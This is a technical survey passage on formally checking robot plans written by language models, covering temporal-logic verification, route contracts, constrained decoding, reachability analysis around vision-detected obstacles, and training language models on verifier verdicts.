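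*As You Wish*, by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, describes a way to decide whether a farm robot's plan or the formula used to check it needs repair. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and another writes the formula, without seeing each other's work. Spot generates sample missions that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the farmer's request. If they don't, the formula has to change. If they do, a model checker compares the plan with the formula, and any violation is treated as an error in the plan. The researchers chose this fixed order because the two models could otherwise keep changing their answers without ever agreeing.

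The system produced the intended mission in 63 of 70 trials, with up to ten retries per mission. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. But a mission could match the request and still be unsafe. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. No separate rule kept the robot inside the boundary, so it would have driven out of the field.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) check plans at two levels in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*. In their example, two trucks cross a yard and a robot arm then unloads them. The language model's first plan had the arm unloading while the trucks were still driving, which contradicted the model's own rule that each truck must arrive first. A program can find this contradiction from the order of the tasks alone. With the order corrected, both trucks still reached the crossing point of their routes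 at the same time, although they had to stay a metre apart. Only the tool that computes the movements could detect this conflict. Starting one truck 1.5 seconds later would keep them apart and still meet the 20-second deadline.

With GPT-5 as the language model, 87.9% of missions across seven scenes ended with movements that were feasible and did what the user had asked.

### The route between two permitted places

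A correct rule and a correct check can still miss a violation if one action in the plan stands for many movements. Suppose a robot must never enter the corridor, and its plan is to go to the store room:

Rule: G ¬goto(corridor)

Plan: goto(store_room)

The plan doesn't mention the corridor, so it passes RoboGuard's check. But the navigation software chooses the route, and the shortest one may go through the corridor. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by checking the routes as well as the listed actions.

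GARV requires an action contract, which describes everything an action may cause the robot to do on the map. The contract for goto(store_room) contains every route the navigation software might choose from the robot's current location. The contract for inspecting an object includes the drive to the object if the robot's documentation lists driving as part of inspection.

GARV then explores combinations of the robot's location, the state of the rule's automaton and the current position in the plan. For a map with |V| places, an automaton with |Q| states and a plan with m actions, there are at most |V| × |Q| × (m + 1) combinations. If no reachable combination breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate. Otherwise it can return a route that breaks the rule.

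Say the robot is in the office, and the store room is 12 m away through the corridor or 20 m away through the hall. The result depends on the contract:

| Routes the robot may take | Result |
|---|---|
| Hall only | Certificate |
| Corridor only | Violating route: office, corridor, store room |
| Either | Violating route: office, corridor, store room |

In the last case, the robot might choose the hall, but the certificate has to cover every permitted route. If the system can make the robot follow a particular route, however, one safe route is enough. GARV then removes all the combinations that break the rule and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest remaining route. Here that would be the 20 m route through the hall. Das and colleagues call this a safe refinement because it keeps the plan's actions and destinations and only fills in the route. This repair doesn't require prompting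 the language model again.

The researchers prove that a certificate is correct if the contract includes everything the robot may do and the automaton recognises every violation. A passage missing from the map or an undocumented movement can invalidate the certificate.

In 12 test cases with a hazard hidden on the route, a check of the listed actions accepted every plan, while a check of the routes rejected them all. All 16 control cases also gave the right result. Das and colleagues then used a language-model planner with RoboGuard's rules in 14 cases. RoboGuard generated the correct rule for all four maps but accepted two plans whose routes led through a forbidden construction area. Five other cases gave no verdict because the planner and the checker used different formats for inspecting an object.

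In 90 further tests, the researchers placed a hazard on the shortest route. GARV found a safe route in 72 of them, and the other 18 had no safe route within the permitted length. On a map with 100 places, the search typically took about two milliseconds or less. But deleting the forbidden place from the map and finding the shortest remaining route worked just as well in all 90 tests.

GARV's more elaborate search is useful when a rule depends on earlier events. For example, a robot might be allowed into an area only after passing a checkpoint, and deleting the area from the map would keep the robot out permanently. The researchers tested such rules only on small maps and ran none of the experiments on a physical robot.

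### Blocking a forbidden step before it is written

*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, avoids most repairs by checking the plan while the language model writes it. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and picking one. SELP changes these probabilities using a technique called constrained decoding.

Suppose a drone must visit landmark B before landmark A. The model has written "Goto" and gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The rule's automaton shows that if the drone visits A first, no continuation can satisfy the rule. SELP sets the probability of A to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25, which gives B 0.76 and D 0.16. The model picks again and will probably choose B.

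This check also blocks a step that breaks no rule yet but makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules later. It tests steps only against the formula, so it can't detect a locked door or an empty battery that the formula doesn't include. It also needs control over the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service offers.

SELP enforces whatever formula it has, so Wu and colleagues use voting to make the formula more reliable. A language model rephrases the user's command 20 times, and a second model translates each version into a formula ten times. The Spot tool groups the 200 formulas by meaning, so equivalent formulas count together even if they are written differently, and SELP uses a formula from the largest group. Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone tasks and from 87.4% to 95.2% for robot arm tasks.

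Voting can't catch a mistake that most of the candidate formulas share, and neither can NeuroSTAR's comparison of formulas. The researchers argue that if a model is right more than half the time, the vote will very probably pick a correct formula, which would be true if the model's errors were independent.

SELP's plans satisfied the user's full instructions in 95.2% of drone tasks and 93.6% of robot-arm tasks. The Safety Chip, which prompts the language model again after each violation, scored 84.4% on the drone tasks and 73.2% on the robot-arm tasks, and took four to seven times as long to plan. SELP's planner, a small Llama 2 model, had also been trained on tens of thousands of suitable plans. Without this training, SELP scored 77.8% on the drone tasks, less than the Safety Chip, and 81.4% on the robot-arm tasks. With the training but without constrained decoding, which blocks bad steps,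 it scored 80.8% and 69.6%. Constrained decoding clearly helps, but it doesn't account for all of SELP's advantage over prompting again.

### Checks that leave the judgement to a language model

Some systems use temporal logic only to guide a language model as it repairs a plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into an LTL formula and uses Spot to check the formula's syntax. A language model then reads the plan a few steps at a time, using the formula's predicates to decide whether to keep, move or remove each step or add a missing one. No program tests the plan against the formula.

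Such a test would not always help. For making tea, the example formula is

F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve

which also allows a robot to serve the tea before it heats the water. In the experiments, the logic made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected plans had a similarity of 0.183 to the reference plans, and 0.178 when the researchers left out the formulas. Without the language model's review, it fell to 0.072. The review repeats until the plan stops changing, and the algorithm sets no limit, so a model that keeps adding and removing the same step would never finish.

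A real model checker can also give a misleading verdict if a language model supplies everything it checks. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 English descriptions of planning problems and proposed plans. GPT-5 wrote a transition system for the plan and an LTL formula for the goal, and a model checker checked the system against the formula. The verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines precision (the share of approved plans that are valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that are approved). The score excludes the 6.87% of cases in which GPT-5's output was unusable.

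When GPT-5 judged the plans without the model checker, it scored 99.65% and took about a third of the time. The model checker's calculations were presumably correct, but GPT-5 could make mistakes in each translation. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's transition systems passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. For example, if GPT-5 leaves out the requirement that a block must be clear before the arm lifts it, a plan that no robot could carry out can pass the check.

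SafePilot reduces the risk of such errors by having an expert review the rules and by requiring the plan in a fixed format, so an ordinary program can read each step without another translation.

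## Checking robot motion against obstacles described by a vision model

SafePilot's verifier receives the positions of the blocks, or the roads between the cities, as part of the task. A robot driving through an office has to find the chairs and people itself while it moves, and a check on its movements is only as good as what it finds. Two related systems from the Technical University of Munich address this problem. The earlier one measures distances with a laser scanner, and the later one uses a vision-language model to describe what its camera images show.

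### Reachable sets from recorded drives

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o steer a small wheeled robot directly. The model receives the robot's position, heading, scanner readings and distance to the goal. It returns speeds and turning rates for the next few steps, and a safety layer computes where these commands could take the robot.

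The reachable sets in the introduction came from a known equation of motion. A cheap robot with worn wheels may not have an accurate equation, so Hafez and colleagues used recordings instead. They drove the robot through an empty space for 600 steps, recording the command at each step and the robot's state before and after. The method comes from *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020). It keeps every model that could have produced the recordings, because the best-fitting one might be wrong.

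Suppose a robot that receives the speed command *u* for one second moves forward by *bu* + *w* metres. The unknown number *b* describes how strongly the robot responds, and the noise *w* is never more than 1 cm in either direction. In one recording, a command of 0.5 m/s moved the robot 0.48 m. Without the noise it would have moved between 0.47 and 0.49 m, so *b* lies between 0.94 and 0.98. If the next command is 0.2 m/s, *bu* is between 0.188 and 0.196 m, and new noise widens the range to 0.178–0.206 m.

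Somebody has to supply the 1 cm noise bound. If the noise can reach 3 cm, *b* could be as high as 1.02, a value the calculation excluded, and the robot may end up outside the computed range.

On a floor, the range becomes an area, which the method represents as a zonotope. To draw one, start with a centre point *c* and add an arrow for each source of uncertainty. The zonotope contains every point that the arrows can reach together when each is multiplied by some number between −1 and 1:

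Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }

A 20 cm arrow pointing forwards gives a line 40 cm long, because it extends both forwards and backwards from the centre. A 10 cm arrow pointing sideways widens the line into a rectangle of 40 by 20 cm. A slanted third arrow sweeps the rectangle diagonally in both directions, which makes a hexagon.

One step of the calculation is

R(k+1) = M (R(k) × U(k)) + W

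where R(k) is the set of states the robot may be in now, U(k) the set of possible commands, M the set of models that fit the recordings, and W the noise. Adding two zonotopes takes very little work: the program adds their centres and puts all their arrows in one list.

Suppose the robot above starts at (2, 1) on the floor, give or take 5 cm in each direction, and drives along the first axis at 0.2 m/s for one second. The centre moves to (2.192, 1). Three arrows now lie along the direction of travel: 5 cm for the starting position, 0.4 cm for the unknown *b* and 1 cm for the noise. If noise is the only new sideways uncertainty, the sideways arrows are 5 cm and 1 cm. The robot is therefore somewhere in a rectangle of 12.8 by 12 cm. The next step starts from this rectangle, so the set keeps growing.

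This works for linear systems, but a robot that turns is nonlinear. Alanwar and colleagues therefore fit a linear approximation at each step and add two margins, one for the approximation's error at the recorded points and one for the gaps between those points. The second margin equals L\*δ, where L\* limits how quickly the robot's response can change and δ is the largest distance to the nearest recorded point. They call both numbers "non-trivial in practice" to determine, and they left the second margin out of their own nonlinear simulation, although the computed set still enclosed the true one. Hafez and colleagues estimate L\* from the recordings. That estimate is too low if the recordings miss the steepest change the robot is capable of, so they have to assume that they collected enough data.

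### What the theorem assumes

If a reachable set overlaps an obstacle, the safety layer adjusts the commands itself instead of asking GPT-4o for another plan. It uses gradient descent, a series of small changes that each push the sets further from the obstacle. If it can't find a safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe whatever commands GPT-4o proposes, provided that every plan goes through this procedure. The proof is by induction, like the one for fail-safe driving. It assumes that the noise stays within its bound, that the recordings are sufficient, that the robot can brake to a standstill in a fixed number of steps, that obstacles don't move, and that the robot senses all of them instantly.

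The researchers tested the system on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. They also tested it on a JetRacer, a model car, in a laboratory. They report no collisions but don't give the number of runs. GPT-4o tended to answer with a speed of zero, so they told it that the minimum was 0.1 m/s, though the safety layer could still choose zero. Checking a three-step plan against three obstacles took 0.04 seconds, and checking a ten-step plan against five took 0.22 seconds. GPT-4o's rate limits allowed at most 1.5 plans per second. An alternative filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for this system, and still allowed some collisions.

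The theorem's assumption about sensing is stronger than it sounds. In the house, the scanner returned 19 readings across 90 degrees, or one every five degrees. Two metres away, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart, so a chair leg can fit between them. The robot would probably detect the leg as it came closer, but the theorem does not allow for missed or delayed detection.

### Two robots and five gates

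*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to two robots. One is a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a camera. The other is an SVEA, a small robot car without a camera. Both send their position and motion data to a central server, and the Go2 also sends video.

A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the scene. It lists objects with their outlines in the image and a confidence score, marks the floor that looks traversable, and names possible goals, such as an open door. A text model, Qwen3, reads the description and proposes one of five labels, among them "proceed", "replan" and "hold". It never outputs a speed or a steering angle. Ordinary programs do the rest, and a movement command has to pass five gates:

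| Gate | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Timing | The camera image and both robots' data come from nearly the same moment |
| Format | The scene description is complete and consistent |
| Geometry | A program can turn the description into areas on the floor |
| Reachability | The robot's possible movements satisfy three conditions |
| Freshness | The command has not expired |

If any gate fails, the server withholds the movement and sends a cautious instruction such as "hold" or "stop".

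The program locates each object on the floor by following lines of sight from the camera through the object's outline in the image to the ground. This requires a flat floor and a well-calibrated camera. The program then computes a reachable tube for each robot, which is the union of its reachable sets over the next 1.5 seconds. It computes these sets from a simple equation for a vehicle that moves in the direction it faces, plus a fixed allowance for disturbances, rather than from recorded drives.

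With R_G and R_S for the tubes of the Go2 and the SVEA, O⁺ for the enlarged obstacles and C for the corridor of traversable floor, the three reachability conditions are:

- R_i ∩ O⁺ = ∅: the tube of robot *i* touches no enlarged obstacle.
- R_i ⊆ C: the tube stays entirely inside the corridor.
- R_G ∩ R_S = ∅: the two tubes don't overlap.

The car needs its own check because a movement that is safe for the Go2 may not be safe a few metres away. This check uses the obstacles and corridor from the Go2's camera and a tube computed from the car's own position and speed.

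As printed, the separation condition leaves out the robots' size. The tubes describe the robots' centre points, which is fine for checking against obstacles because the obstacles are enlarged to include the robot's size. The comparison between the two tubes makes no such allowance, so the condition could allow two robots to have their centres 30 cm apart and their bodies touching. The software may well add the robots' outlines before it compares the tubes, but the formula should include them as well.

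### How much to enlarge an obstacle

The program enlarges every obstacle in all directions by

r = r_robot + r_loc + r_perc + r_delay + r_margin

The term r_robot is the robot's size, included so that the program can treat the robot as a point. The localisation term r_loc covers errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The perception term r_perc grows when the vision model is less confident or the projection onto the floor is less precise. The communication term r_delay covers the distance the robot travels while the server receives data, computes and replies. The last term, r_margin, is a reserve for everything else.

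Dwedar and colleagues give no numerical value for any of the five terms, but the delay term can be estimated by multiplying the robots' speed by the duration of the whole process, which they put at about 1.2 seconds. The result is about 11 cm at the robots' average speed of 0.09 m/s. At the highest speed they recorded, about 1 m/s, it is about 1.2 m, which would block many indoor corridors.

The detection results are good evidence that confidence alone is a poor guide to the perception term. The model detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 at an average distance of 0.91 m. Cabinets were about as close, but their average confidence was only 0.61, so a margin based on confidence would have been narrower around people than around cabinets. Of the 973 detections, 89 had no usable confidence score. The program sensibly kept these obstacles and assigned them the greatest uncertainty.

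The sum has no term for the obstacle's own movement. Dwedar and colleagues write that the enlargement accounts for a person's motion, but r_delay describes the robot, and the enlarged area stays fixed for the whole 1.5 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, in addition to 1.7 m while the server is computing. SanDRA's set-based prediction would let the area grow with each step. Without something similar, the obstacle condition gives a guarantee only for stationary obstacles. The robots' low speed and frequent new checks make a collision less likely, but the proof includes neither.

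### Commands that expire

A command computed from an old image can be dangerous even if the calculation was correct. Each command therefore carries a time stamp, and a robot discards it once it is older than T_valid. Dwedar and colleagues require

T_valid ≥ T_total + margin

where T_total is the time the whole pipeline takes. Otherwise commands would routinely expire before they arrived.

The design allows 750 milliseconds for the vision model, 300 for Qwen3, 100 for the reachability checks of both robots, and 50 for everything else, for a total of 1.2 seconds. These are estimates, not measurements. In the experiments, commands stayed valid for 1.5 seconds when the path was clear and 2 seconds when a person was moving about.

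The inequality keeps the system usable but doesn't ensure safety, although Dwedar and colleagues call it a safety condition. A command that stayed valid for an hour would satisfy it, so safety also requires an upper limit. The tube covers only 1.5 seconds, which suggests one. If the tube and the time stamp both start from the same snapshot of the scene, a command that is valid for 2 seconds can begin after the period it was checked for. It also seems odd that commands stay valid longest in the scene that changes fastest.

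At the slow end of the estimated ranges, the pipeline takes about 2.04 seconds. Every command would then have expired by the time it arrived, and the robots would stand still, which is the right behavior when the pipeline is too slow.

### What the tests counted

Dwedar and colleagues recorded four scenarios totaling 65.1 seconds. At 30 decision cycles per second and nine candidate paths per cycle, the system ran 1,953 cycles and checked 17,577 paths. It approved movement in 778 cycles and withheld approval in the other 1,175.

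| Scenario | Cycles | Movement approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Office, driving towards a goal | 720 | 56.4 |
| Stairwell | 361 | 0 |
| Corridor with a pedestrian | 421 | 47.7 |
| Person continuously at close range | 451 | 37.9 |
| All | 1,953 | 39.8 |

The approval rate changes in the right direction, and the zero rate at the stairwell is a success. But the number of cycles makes the test look larger than it was. If one pass through the pipeline takes 1.2 seconds, 36 cycles go by before it finishes. A server that handles one image at a time would complete about 54 passes in 65 seconds, so most cycles must have reused an earlier description or overlapped with other passes.

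The 1,175 withheld cycles also can't all be counted as dangerous proposals, because Qwen3 can propose "hold" itself, although Dwedar and colleagues write that the gate overrode it in each cycle. They observed failures at the timing and format gates and violations of the separation condition, but give no separate counts for them, and none of the four scenarios was designed to test separation. They propose running the system without the reachability check or without the vision model for comparison, but leave this for future work. The results therefore don't show how many collisions the gates prevented.

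In the close-range scenario, the system's internal safety state was "unsafe" in 68.5% of cycles, yet the system approved movement in 37.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so in at least 6% of cycles it approved movement while its state was "unsafe". The state probably reflects how close the person was rather than the result of the reachability check, since Dwedar and colleagues intend the robot to move past a nearby person if it has a verified corridor.

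### An obstacle the vision model never reports

Suppose a box is on the floor 3 m ahead, and the system places it at 3.2 m. If the system enlarges the obstacle by a margin of 0.5 m, the forbidden area starts at 2.7 m and still covers the front of the real box. Enlargement handles misplaced objects well as long as the error is smaller than the margin.

Now suppose the vision model doesn't mention the box. The program has nothing to enlarge. In the notation of the paper, where ⊕ B(r) means enlarging by the distance *r*,

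∅ ⊕ B(r) = ∅ for every r

so even a margin of 10 m would make no difference. The data are synchronised, the description is well formed, the geometry is consistent and the command is fresh. The tube can't touch an obstacle that isn't in the set, so the obstacle condition is true, and the robot receives permission to drive into the box.

If the vision model misses a box, the corridor condition can still prevent a collision, provided the model left the floor around the box out of the traversable area. At the stairwell, the corridor condition alone rejected all 3,249 candidate paths, as there was no obstacle to hit in any of the 361 cycles. However, the corridor comes from the same model and the same image, so a model that overlooks a grey box on a grey carpet may well describe the whole carpet as traversable. In 56.2% of all cycles the model detected no object, and an empty list looks the same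 whether the floor is clear or the model missed something. The car is most at risk because it has no camera of its own that might detect the box.

Dwedar and colleagues acknowledge that enlargement can't make up for systematic failures of the vision model or fully correct a badly calibrated camera. They also name the central server as a single point of failure. They limit their claims to two slow robots in an uncluttered laboratory with one moving person, and don't present the system as a certified safety controller.

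In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that two vision models missed objects in simulated rooms far more often than they invented them. A compressed seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL missed objects in 46.6% of samples and invented them in 2.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed objects in 23.8% and invented them in 4.6%. Enlarging obstacles can't correct for a missed object, whereas an invented one only causes a needless stop. Many household objects are too small to stop a robot, though, and newer models may do better.

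The wording of the prompt may contribute to a vision model's omissions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that models given a narrow task leave out dangers they are able to report. When asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a life-threatening second finding in 8% of the written cases. When asked for everything significant, it did so in almost all of them. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios. In a test of 24 scenarios, a separate model with an open-ended prompt recovered every omitted finding, so asking a second, open-ended question about the image could be a simple way to catch omissions. It would help less with objects that the model can't make out.

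In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), most errors concerned contact rather than missing objects. In one case, a wall filled the view from a robot's gripper camera, and the model dismissed the collision because the robot's body was behind the camera. Dwedar and colleagues avoid some of these errors by having a program calculate positions and distances.

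### Obstacles from a range sensor

One reply is to take the obstacles from a sensor that measures distance and leave only the choice of direction to the language model. Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, did this with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The model proposes small moves, such as a 15-degree turn or 25 cm forwards. A laser scanner builds a map of the distance to the nearest surface, and a planner accepts a path only if the clearance *h* satisfies

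h(next step) ≥ 0.95 × h(now)

at every step of 0.05 seconds. With 1 m of clearance, the robot may lose up to 5 cm per step, or 1 m/s. With 10 cm left, it may approach at only 0.1 m/s. If no path qualifies, the robot stops. The proof treats this stop as instantaneous, which is optimistic for a walking humanoid.

The humanoid collided in all 60 runs of a set of long tasks without the safety layer, and in none with it. This comparison is uneven because the researchers also switched off the ordinary path planner in the version without the safety layer. In a fairer test, they kept the planner on in both versions and placed a new obstacle in front of the moving robot. The robot collided in all 20 runs without the clearance rule and in none with it.

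The four-legged robot had an older scanner and still collided in 20% of simple tasks and 8% of complex ones, mostly with thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and things in its blind spots. Kulkarni and colleagues write that "absent geometry cannot be certified". A range sensor can miss objects too, but for different reasons than a vision model. A scanner is unlikely to miss a grey box because of its colour, but it might detect nothing at the top of a descending staircase.

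### Treating unseen space as occupied

The other reply is to have the verifier treat everything the robot hasn't yet sensed as an obstacle. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) do this in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*. They compute the states from which the robot might be unable to avoid entering unknown space. Any planner may drive until the robot reaches the edge of that set, where a safe controller takes over. *SCOPE* (2026) similarly requires every movement to stay inside space the robot has already observed and certified as free. If part of the way to the goal isn't certified yet, the robot first looks for a viewpoint from which it can see that part.

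This protects against a box hidden behind the desk, but not against a visible box that the vision model misses. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that sensors work perfectly within their range, so anything in view counts as correctly classified. They also assume that nothing moves. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) instead assumes that every hidden area may contain something moving, up to a known maximum speed. If that speed is 1.5 m/s, the robot has to allow for a person being up to 1.5 m outside the hidden area one second from now.

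The corridor condition in Dwedar and colleagues' system rightly lets a robot drive only where the floor has been declared free. The weakness is that the vision model alone makes this declaration. The server could require a range sensor to confirm it, and treat an obstacle as real if either source reports one. The range sensor would then detect the overlooked box, and the vision model would still detect the stairs. A collision would require both to miss the same object, which might happen with a thin wire. The drawback is that the robot would stop more often, in a system that already withholds movement 60% of the time.

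## Using the verifier's verdicts to improve the language model

The systems described so far use a verdict to accept, reject or repair a single plan. Developers can also use a large collection of verdicts to train the language model before deployment, because the collection shows which kinds of plan tend to pass. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on such a collection so that it would write better driving instructions.

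### From instructions to a ranking

People first describe each traffic situation as a transition system. For a junction with traffic lights, the states record whether the light is green and whether a car or pedestrian is present. People also supply 15 traffic rules in LTL. The rest is automatic:

1. The language model receives a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and writes a list of steps. It does this several times, which gives several different lists.
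2. The model rewrites each list in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A program turns each list into an automaton with one state per step.
4. A model checker called NuSMV combines the automaton with the transition system and tests each of the 15 rules against everything that can happen in the combination.
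5. A program compares the answers to the same task in pairs and prefers the one that satisfies more rules.
6. A training method called direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other one less so.

Ten answers to one task give 45 pairs, so data accumulate quickly. Yang and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs. The share of the 15 rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, and it also rose on tasks not in the training data.

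The ranking is crude because every rule counts equally. An answer loses one point whether its plan drives the car at a pedestrian or waits forever at a green light. The training also ignores the counterexamples, which are the most useful feedback when a model repairs a single plan.

### A right turn before and after training

Before training, the model's plan for turning right was to drive forward on green, look left for cars, then check for pedestrians on the right, and turn if there were none. This plan broke the fifth rule:

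G ( (car_from_left ∨ pedestrian_at_right) → ¬turn_right )

In NuSMV's counterexample, the light turns red and a car approaches from the left just after the driver has looked that way. The plan doesn't include a second look, so the driver turns into that car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the steps would be unlikely to notice this case.

After training, the plan was to check for cars and pedestrians together and turn only if there were neither. It passed all 15 rules. However, the proof treats checking and turning as simultaneous, so no car can appear in between. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* also gives the plan in NuSMV's own language in its appendix, where the turn comes one step after the check. The code allows a car to appear during that step, so the plan as printed breaks the same rule as before.

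The new plan also allows the car to turn right on red without stopping, since the turn doesn't depend on the light. One rule requires a stop whenever the light isn't green, but only "eventually", so stopping after the turn satisfies the rule.

### Rewriting the prompt instead

Training requires access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses the verdicts to improve its prompt. GPT-4o writes a plan, and the verifier computes the share of rules the plan breaks. The system tries to reduce this share, which is 0.2 for a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules. Another call to a language model produces a written criticism of the result, and a further call uses that criticism to rewrite the prompt. The system repeats this ten times, with 20 sample plans each time.

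In one example, the original plan let a robot turn left at a stop sign without stopping if nobody was around. With the final prompt, the model's plan made the robot stop when the light wasn't green or a pedestrian was present. People can read the final prompt to see what changed, which they can't do with retrained weights.

The main tests used driving tasks for a Jackal, the wheeled robot from the RoboGuard experiments. The table compares LAD-VF with other prompting methods and with the 2023 training method.

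| Method | Rules satisfied on test tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 1.3 |
| LAD-VF with an older prompt optimiser | 68.3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 80.0 |
| LAD-VF | 86.0 |
| LAD-VF with worked examples | 95.0 |
| Training on ranked pairs | 97.8 |

The abstract reports a rise from 60% to over 90%, but the detailed results show a rise from 31.7% to 86.0%, and LAD-VF exceeds 90% on these tasks only with worked examples. The 86% may also come from an easier test than the 15 rules the paper describes, because a comparison of rule sets lists the same 86% for three rules and 71% for ten. The weakest baseline, which lists the rules in the prompt, is also unreliable because it scored 1.3% here and 45% in a later test on the same robot.

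The improved prompt transferred well to other robots. With new rules and a new vocabulary inserted by Yang and colleagues, it scored 88% for an indoor delivery robot and 85% for a robot arm, compared with 90% for driving. The model trained on ranked pairs also scored 90% for driving but only 63% and 75% for the new robots. Each new task had just one or two rules, so the test was fairly limited.

### Average compliance and the next plan

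Very different models can have the same average of 93%. If every plan breaks exactly one of 15 rules, the average is 93.3% and no plan is fully compliant. The average is also 93.3% if 14 of every 15 plans comply with every rule and the other one breaks them all.

Even a perfect average would not guarantee the next plan. What the model checker proves has the form

M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ

where M is the model of the traffic, C is the automaton for one plan, ⊗ combines the two, and Φ is a rule. For the next request, the language model writes a new plan, C′, and the proof for C doesn't cover it. Training or a better prompt makes it more likely that C′ will pass. But the language model itself doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing has been proved about what it will write.

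The proof for C also holds only for the model M. Yang and colleagues warn that the guarantees are "no longer valid" if M leaves out a transition that real traffic allows.

Yang and colleagues' own left-turn example shows the problem. After training, the plan was to turn left whenever the left-turn light was green and otherwise stop. One of the 15 rules forbids turning while a car approaches from the left. The plan never checks for such a car, yet it passed every rule, apparently because the model of this junction contains no cars from the left. On a real road, a driver running a red light could come from the left. They suggest using a simulator to check whether the model is complete, but this reveals an omission only if the missing event occurs in the simulation.

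### Obeying the rules without getting anywhere

A car that never moves satisfies 12 of the 15 rules. That is 80%, well above the 60% that Llama 2 achieved before training, so the ranking would prefer a parked car to a typical early plan. The other three rules require some movement, for instance

G ( green_light → F ¬stop )

which means that after every green light, the car eventually does something other than stop. These rules are a sensible counterweight, but they apply only where there is a green light or a stop sign. The model of a roundabout has neither, so on that model alone a parked car would satisfy all 15 rules.

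The movement can also be the wrong one. A car that is supposed to turn left satisfies the formula above by going straight. A stronger requirement names the task, such as F turn_left. But the car can't meet this requirement lawfully if the light never turns green, so it needs an assumption about the light:

G F green_left → F turn_left

In words, if the left-turn light keeps turning green, the car eventually turns left.

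The trained plans in the paper still move the car rather than leave it parked, but the left-turn plan lost a useful precaution. Before training, it had the car wait for oncoming traffic to clear even after the left-turn light went green. That plan failed a rule against turning without a green light, presumably because the light could change during the wait. Checking the light again before turning would have fixed this. The trained plan omits the wait instead, which did not lower its ranking because no rule requires waiting for oncoming traffic when the left-turn light is green.

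### Verdicts as rewards

Recent systems use the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, and several of them reward progress directly. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, from the group behind SafePilot, trained small language models to plan robot tasks. The verifier puts each plan into one of five categories:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| An action is impossible | −0.9 to −0.7 |
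| A safety rule is broken | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but the goal is not reached | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe, and the goal is reached | 1 |

In the middle three categories, the reward depends on how much closer the plan gets to the goal, which a conventional planner measures in remaining steps. A safe plan earns −0.2 if it makes no progress and about −0.17 if it gets halfway to a goal eight steps away. Doing nothing therefore earns more than breaking a rule but far less than finishing the task.

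A reward for partial progress can create its own loopholes. Fan and colleagues give partial credit according to how far a plan gets before its first violation. They divide this by the length of a correct plan, because dividing by the length of the model's own plan would give a high score to a very short plan that failed at its last step.

The choice of training data also affects how often a model breaks safety rules. Xu and colleagues kept only problems in which the safety rule blocked the obvious plan but left another one possible. A model trained on these problems broke a rule in 0.8% of the plans that reached the goal, compared with 80% after training on plans without safety rules.

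Training three small models to imitate verified plans raised their success rate from zero to between 59 and 67%, and further training with the rewards raised it to between 70.5 and 76%. Without this training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26.5% and 31% of the same problems. These two models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, so the comparison probably understates what they can do.

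Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found that such gains may not extend to new kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten types of planning problem, using a verifier's verdicts as rewards. It solved 78% of new problems of those types but none of 500 problems of two other types. On the unfamiliar types, its plans were mostly well formed and rarely included an impossible action, but they went in loops or otherwise made no progress towards the goal. The reward probably did not cause this, because a version trained only on example plans failed in the same way. A larger model or more varied training might do better.

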